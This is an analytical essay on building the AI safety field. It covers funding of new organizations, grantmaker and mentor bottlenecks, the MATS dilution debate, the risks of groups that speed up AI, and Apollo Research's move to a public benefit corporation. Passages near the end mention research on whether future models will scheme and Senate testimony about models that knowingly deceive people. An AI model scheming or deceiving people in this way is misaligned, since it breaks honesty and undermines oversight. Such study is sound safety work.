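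The LTFF closed in August 2026. Its head, Caleb Parikh, explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that other grantmakers now ran large programmes in the same areas and that the fund's managers had other valuable work to do. Some of the grants Parikh found most exciting, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, had also created legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and longtermist projects, and $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

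The successor's team argues that the field lacks organizations, since money is useful only if somebody can hire people and run projects with it. They also think more people would try to found something if the attempt cost them less. Hobbhahn makes a similar case for a starter package. But Manifund says the fund usually grants $10,000 to $150,000, and at Hobbhahn's rates even $150,000 would support a five-person group for less than four months.

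### Which founders do funders want?

On 9 September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a public call for people to start AI safety organizations. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three levels of funding: $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, $2 million to $20 million to launch and grow, and $20 million to more than $200 million to establish or expand a major organization. A year-long starter package for five people would fit easily within the lowest level.

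Hobbhahn would have fully funded "a fairly junior group of researchers" for a year if they had a somewhat reasonable plan. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, is particularly interested in founders with qualifications such as deep research expertise, experience founding or scaling organizations, and experience building complex or security-critical systems. It thinks many people, especially staff at frontier AI companies, could have more impact by starting their own projects. Junior groups are not excluded, and a team can apply before it has a legal entity. But Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* identifies "top talent" as the bottleneck, whereas Hobbhahn believed that a lot of good talent was already waiting for a place.

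West's argument also remains plausible. Coefficient Giving tells applicants that some projects belong at an existing organization with the right expertise and reputation, and it invites proposals for new teams there. It has also made large grants for expansion. Redwood Research, which Hobbhahn cited in 2023 as an organization that tried to grow quickly and then scaled down, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity with the help of $68 million over three years. But both began as the kind of small new organization Hobbhahn wanted more of, so someone had to found them before funders could pay for their growth.

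BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes grants, offers something closer to Hobbhahn's package. Its Seed Grants give new projects $20,000 to $200,000 over 6 to 12 months, with a decision in about four weeks. The maximum grant would pay two people for six months at an annual rate of $200,000 each. For five people over the same period, the annual rate would be $80,000 each, which is below Hobbhahn's minimum.

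Starter packages would be cheap for today's funders. One per cent of what Manifund expects them to give in 2026 would support 12 to 37 five-person groups for a year at Hobbhahn's rates.

### Are there too few grantmakers?

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance and policy grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, says that staff time now limits what it can fund. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) estimated that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million. He said that without that person, the money would usually go unspent for another year. Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, but Cotra had described the same problem in 2023, when far less money was available.

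Scott, a commenter who had sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for SFF, found this hard to believe. He could immediately name five organizations, including Apollo and MATS, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. SFF's temporary staff moved millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation, and he asked why Coefficient Giving could not do the same.

Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organization might still need money. Some were waiting for a grantmaker to review them, or had only recently found a use for more money. Others wanted to depend less on Coefficient Giving, or would spend the extra money on work that was useful but not useful enough to fund. Only the review delays come from a shortage of grantmakers. Hiring more grantmakers would not remove the last reason, which Agarwalla had raised in 2023.

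In an earlier recruitment post, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Muehlhauser (2025) wrote that funders received no promising applications for most of the work they wanted done. Staff therefore had to design a project, find someone to lead it and persuade them to take the money, which takes much longer than assessing an application. This looks like half of Hobbhahn's stand-off, since by late 2025 the funders had money and a list of projects, but too few suitable people were coming forward.

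Coefficient Giving also has trouble absorbing junior staff. Muehlhauser said recent graduates had done well as grantmakers, but the team could hire only a limited number before it needed more experienced managers. AI safety organizations gave much the same reason for turning away the applicants Hobbhahn worried about.

Parikh thinks the shortage of people who notice neglected ideas and act on them is a more urgent bottleneck than the hours available for evaluating grants. Full-time grantmakers, in Parikh's view, are often too far from the work to develop that judgement. The LTFF had therefore relied largely on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organizations.

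If staff time is the constraint, small groups are at a disadvantage. Thirty starter packages of $1 million would almost certainly take a grantmaker more work than a single $30 million renewal. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, but it has also moved towards larger grants. Most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

Yet Timaeus, now part of the $160 million Resolution project, began with very little. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), four people gave it $143,000 in August 2023, far less than Hobbhahn would have given. Manifund treats the grant like an investment and calculates that it has grown 53-fold. That figure measures how much a later funder was willing to pay, not how much safer the work has made AI. But the case does show that a small grant to a junior group can create something that a much larger funder later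 wants to expand.

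## Would more organizations lower the field's quality or do harm?

Timaeus had an original idea and people who could develop it. Critics of Hobbhahn's argument doubted that many other new groups would have either. They thought the field mainly lacked good research agendas and experienced mentors, and that founding more organizations wouldn't provide them.

### Are good agendas and mentors too scarce?

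In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn accepted that people usually learn to set a research agenda through years in academia or under a mentor, and that the big AI companies then tend to hire them. But he thought people could also learn by doing it. He knew many people without leadership experience whom he judged able to run an agenda for three to ten people. He expected them to make mistakes at first, but thought that was better than never trying. Until they had ideas of their own, they could replicate others' work or take on projects from established organizations.

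A commenter on a proposed incubator for AI safety organizations thought Hobbhahn had left out the most important option: spending time understanding the problem and looking for new approaches. The commenter expected new groups to default to subjects that already had jobs and funding. Funders who want a concrete plan within a few months make this more likely. A group with six months' funding that tries something risky may have to close when the money runs out, so the commenter thought real exploration needed at least two years of guaranteed funding.

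Short funding favours work that produces quick results, which is a problem for the half-year trials Hobbhahn recommended. One MATS mentor saw a similar pattern at the programme's poster session, where most projects looked shallow. Even when mentors want scholars to think carefully, the scholars' careers benefit most from work they can show to an employer. Timaeus was an exception, despite its small first grant.

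Another commenter, replying to Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders*, saw no point in starting "the 5th evals company or the 4th interp lab". The commenter argued that founders should work on something everyone else is neglecting, which they cannot discover by asking everyone else. Kidd answered that there were only three or four evals organizations of a decent size, which was very few for so many large and changing models. That is a good answer for evals, where each new model creates more work, but it is less convincing for a small interpretability group that repeats what a better-equipped one has already done.

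Hobbhahn agreed that mentorship was a huge bottleneck. He argued that many capable mentors had comfortable jobs at the big companies and little reason to take on newcomers, so new organizations would give more people a chance to learn to mentor. A commenter on *AI safety field building projects I'd like to see* recalled a MATS organizer saying that only about 15 people could do this kind of mentoring. The supply later turned out to be larger. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026.

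Neel Nanda is an encouraging example. Kidd recalled that when he first asked Nanda to mentor, Nanda had relatively few papers and little mentoring experience. Kidd now considers him one of the most impactful mentors in the field. But MATS can now choose among many would-be mentors, unlike a new organization with one inexperienced leader.

### How much would the next thousand researchers add?

An unequal spread of talent affects how much the field gains from growth, even if it doesn't limit the field's size. Suppose, for illustration, that the best researcher produces one unit of value, the second best half a unit, the third best a third, and so on. The best 500 would together produce about 6.8 units, and the best 5,000 about 9.1, so a field ten times larger would produce only 34% more. If value fell with the square of rank, so that the second best produced a quarter of a unit, the same growth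 would add about 0.1%.

These figures assume that employers have already found the best 500 people. If they had picked 500 of the 5,000 at random, hiring the rest would multiply expected output by ten. Real employers do much better than chance but are far from perfect. The case for growth therefore depends heavily on Hobbhahn's claim that it is hard to predict who will have an impact.

Newcomers could contribute more by joining the best researchers' teams than by doing their own research. In the first illustration, doubling the output of the top ten researchers would add 2.9 units, while 4,500 newcomers working on their own ideas would add 2.3. But most of the top ten probably already have an employer, so this supports expanding their teams more than starting new organizations.

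### Did growth lower the quality of MATS?

Kidd said he did not really understand the fear of dilution, the worry that fast growth lowers a field's average quality, shared understanding or commitment to its purpose. He thought funders and advanced training programmes could keep their standards high by selecting carefully, and could slow growth as a last resort. Most smart people do not work on AI safety, so newcomers might be as good as those already in the field. Even if average quality fell, he expected the field to achieve more in total.

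Kidd added that the leading AI companies had grown two- to threefold a year, apparently unconcerned by dilution. That comparison is not very reassuring, because a company can see from its products and revenue whether its new staff are useful, while AI safety researchers have no such measure of whether they are making AI safer.

One commenter argued that the speed of growth also matters, because newcomers need time to absorb a field's knowledge before they pass it on to the next group. If the field grew 3.2-fold each year, as Hobbhahn prefers, more than two-thirds of its members would always have less than a year's experience. At the 40% annual growth that McAleese measured, the share is about 29% if nobody leaves.

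Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, thought Kidd was wrong about selection. He argued that people whom a field attracts and then rejects feel they deserve its resources. Some learn to imitate whatever the selectors are looking for, which makes every test less informative. In the worst case, they try to weaken the field's judgement so they can get in. Habryka compared this to the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

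Kidd said he had felt little such pressure, and that the bar at MATS had risen with every programme for four years. Habryka was astonished and thought the median participant had obviously become worse over the last few cohorts. He claimed that half of the participants could not explain, at the end of the programme, why AI might be an existential risk.

Kidd replied that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). Kidd also said that mentors' ratings, coding test scores and job placements had all improved.

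The acceptance rate does not settle the question, as Kidd himself agreed. A programme with 100 strong applicants and 200 weak ones, whose tests pass 80% of the strong and 5% of the weak, would admit 80 strong people and 10 weak ones, an acceptance rate of 30%. If 2,000 more weak applicants applied, it would admit 110 weak people along with the same 80 strong ones. The acceptance rate would fall to 8%, but the cohort would be much worse. Habryka's theory predicts this kind of increase in weak applicants. But the rate would also fall if there were more strong applicants and MATS was choosing the best of them.

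The mentors' ratings are better evidence, though Habryka suspected they had risen because more mentors now wanted only machine-learning skill. Kidd thought this was basically correct, and a good thing. He denied that half the participants couldn't explain the risk, but agreed that the average scholar now spent more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy. So Kidd and Habryka were partly judging different qualities, and each could be right about the one he cared about.

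A participant who had attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that quality had gone down slightly. They found a few people in the earlier cohort more impressive, but said it also had more people who were very incompetent. Some members of the eighth cohort seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. This is one person's impression, but it contradicts Habryka's "half". It also suggests that better screening may have removed people at both extremes. If a few exceptional people produce most of the value, that could leave the field worse off even as the average improves.

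The change may have a simpler explanation. Another commenter pointed out that the first cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years and were waiting for such a programme. Once those people had attended, later cohorts would have contained more newcomers even if nobody had gamed the tests.

Hobbhahn's argument depends largely on what the rejected applicants are like. He described many of them as experienced engineers and researchers with a solid understanding of alignment. If that was accurate in 2023, employing them would not have diluted the field much. By 2025 the applicant pool was much larger, and a founder could no longer assume that a good programmer who applied for a safety job cared about safety.

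### Do founders need experience in the field?

Habryka wanted people to start more organizations, but he preferred founders who had shown, in public writing or under a good mentor, that they understood the strategic situation. A business that makes something useless eventually runs out of customers, but an AI safety nonprofit gets no comparable signal, so it has to rely more on its leaders' judgement.

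Nanda similarly recommended founding an organization only after some experience in the field, because founders constantly have to decide what is worth doing, with nobody senior to defer to and often no clear sign when they are wrong. He thought this applied even to groups working on an existing agenda, and that most attempts to start interpretability organizations were doomed. He could accept inexperienced founders with an expert partner, but struggled to think of a successful organization without at least one highly experienced co-founder.

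When someone asked whether Apollo had anyone with the experience Nanda described when it started, one reply named Chris Akin, the chief operating officer. Another objected that Nanda meant experience in AI safety, and that Akin's LinkedIn profile listed none. Lee Sharkey would have been a better answer, since he was already mentoring at MATS when the founders met. Apollo is therefore not a counterexample to Nanda's claim, although its director had recently failed to get a job in the field.

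Kidd answered that people learn to found organizations by doing it, much as they learn research. He agreed that strong researchers should lead research organizations, but thought that training, advocacy and product companies needed different skills. He also expected that in a healthy field most start-ups would fail. Hobbhahn's position is similar, except that he was willing to let fairly junior people lead research too.

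### Could new organizations make AI more dangerous?

Hobbhahn argued that little is lost when an organization fails. But a safety organization can do more damage by succeeding at the wrong thing. A commenter called Cleo pointed out that venture capitalists can back many risky companies because they can't lose more than they invest. A safety organization that speeds up dangerous AI could do far more harm than the loss of its donors' money.

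One commenter on Hobbhahn's essay listed several ways extra organizations might cause harm. They could leak dangerous information, accidentally do capabilities research (work that makes AI more powerful), or come into conflict with one another. They could also suffer from the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one of several groups can take a risky step without the others' consent. If each of 10 groups had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous result safe to publish, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would publish it. With 50 groups, the chance would be 92%.

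The commenter proposed making new groups subordinate units with limited access to dangerous information. Fewer people would then be able to make such a mistake alone. Existing leaders would also gain power, and their errors of judgement would affect more of the field.

Hobbhahn agreed that the risk called for caution. He noted that OpenAI had received a large early grant from Open Philanthropy and then became one of the biggest contributors to the race for general AI. He had three replies:

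- An organization with less than about $50 million probably could not train models close to the frontier.
- Funders could choose leaders with a record of caring about safety, whose agendas had little to do with capabilities.
- Organizations could ask trusted outsiders about the risks of their work and publish selectively.

Consultation does reduce the unilateralist's curse, because groups that consult one another no longer decide independently. The point about money is weaker, because an organization can speed up AI without training a frontier model.

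One example is Mechanize, a company that Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had all worked at Epoch, started in 2025 to automate the whole economy. It makes simulated tasks that AI companies can train their models on. Hobbhahn had also worked for Epoch, and in his essay he listed Epoch among the promising new organizations of the previous two years.

Some EA Forum commenters felt betrayed, especially when Epoch publicly wished the departing founders well. One explained that a forecasting group benefits from hiring people who disagree about the risks and sharing information freely with them. That only works if the less worried people do not use what they learn to profit from faster AI. Hobbhahn's advice about choosing leaders would not have prevented the departures, because funders who check a director's motives still cannot stop the staff from leaving to start something else.

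Kidd knew of only two companies of this kind that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promoted safety. Habryka replied that selling training tasks had only just become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within a year or two. Counting organizations is also a poor way to measure harm, because one large company could do more good or harm than 150 small nonprofits. Habryka's central examples of founders from the AI safety world were the people who started OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind.

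Recruitment can have the same effect on a smaller scale. A commenter who had helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with recruitment workshops from 2018 to 2020 recalled that their clearest result was a participant who had seemed uninterested in AI safety but decided to work on it, then a few months later left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities research at OpenAI. Kidd estimated that only about 2% of MATS alumni worked on capabilities at the frontier companies. Another 22% did safety work at for-profit companies, which helps or harms depending on whether it makes the companies' models safer or mainly easier to sell.

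### Has Apollo kept its purpose?

Hobbhahn saw venture capital as a realistic source of money for safety organizations, partly because there are many more venture capitalists than donors. He warned founders to be honest about their goals and to check that investors shared them, because otherwise they would clash with their investors and fail to reduce catastrophic risks. A commenter on Kidd's post was more pessimistic, and expected founders who needed venture capital to produce ideas that looked good to investors but did nothing for safety.

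On 20 January 2026, Apollo left its fiscal sponsor and became a public benefit corporation. Apollo Research (2026) said demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand at scale. The investment firm 50Y led its first funding round, and investors offered more than Apollo wanted to raise. A separate team would build products, beginning with tools that monitor AI coding agents. Donors would continue to pay for some of the research and governance work.

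The founders had said from the beginning that this might happen, so donors had fair warning. The new company also paid the nonprofit for its intellectual property, at a price an outside firm had assessed. But Hobbhahn's 2023 worry about auditors with a profit motive still applies after the market's growth.

Apollo introduced "mission directors" to deal with it. These board members are independent of the company and its funders, and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasting rapid AI progress. Mission directors hold one of the board's three seats and will hold two if the board grows to six. In either case, the other directors can outvote them two to one, unless their mandate gives them a power that Apollo did not describe.

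Apollo Research also has rules against conflicts of interest in its evals. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses payment that depends on the results and accepts no separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in evaluating it. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts, but AI companies still pay Apollo to test their models, so Apollo, like any auditor, has an incentive to keep its clients.

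There is little sign so far that commercial work has displaced Apollo's research. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), its main research question is now whether and how future models will come to scheme (secretly pursue their own aims). Evals of today's models now come second, because they cannot show what the next generation will do. This change does not look profit-driven, since research on future models has fewer obvious customers than testing current ones. Apollo had also opened a San Francisco office with three people and hoped to have at least ten there by the end of the year, in both research and product jobs.

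*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evals, including those by Apollo, METR and AISI, have ended up helping the AI companies. That objection would apply even if Apollo had remained a nonprofit. A commenter on Kidd's post argued that safety nonprofits take their direction largely from funders, AI companies and Bay Area prestige, so donations bring pressures too.

Apollo has gained influence since the conversion. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) described warning a Senate subcommittee on 30 September about models that knowingly deceive people. He founded Apollo to study this problem, but the company also sells monitoring tools and so benefits when legislators take such warnings seriously.

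Apollo's dispute with OpenAI is better evidence of independence. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed a four-month safety pilot. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users, or whether safeguards would detect this. A company that mainly wanted to please its customers would probably have kept quiet. But Apollo could only complain, because any outside evaluator, whatever its legal form, depends on AI companies for access to their models.
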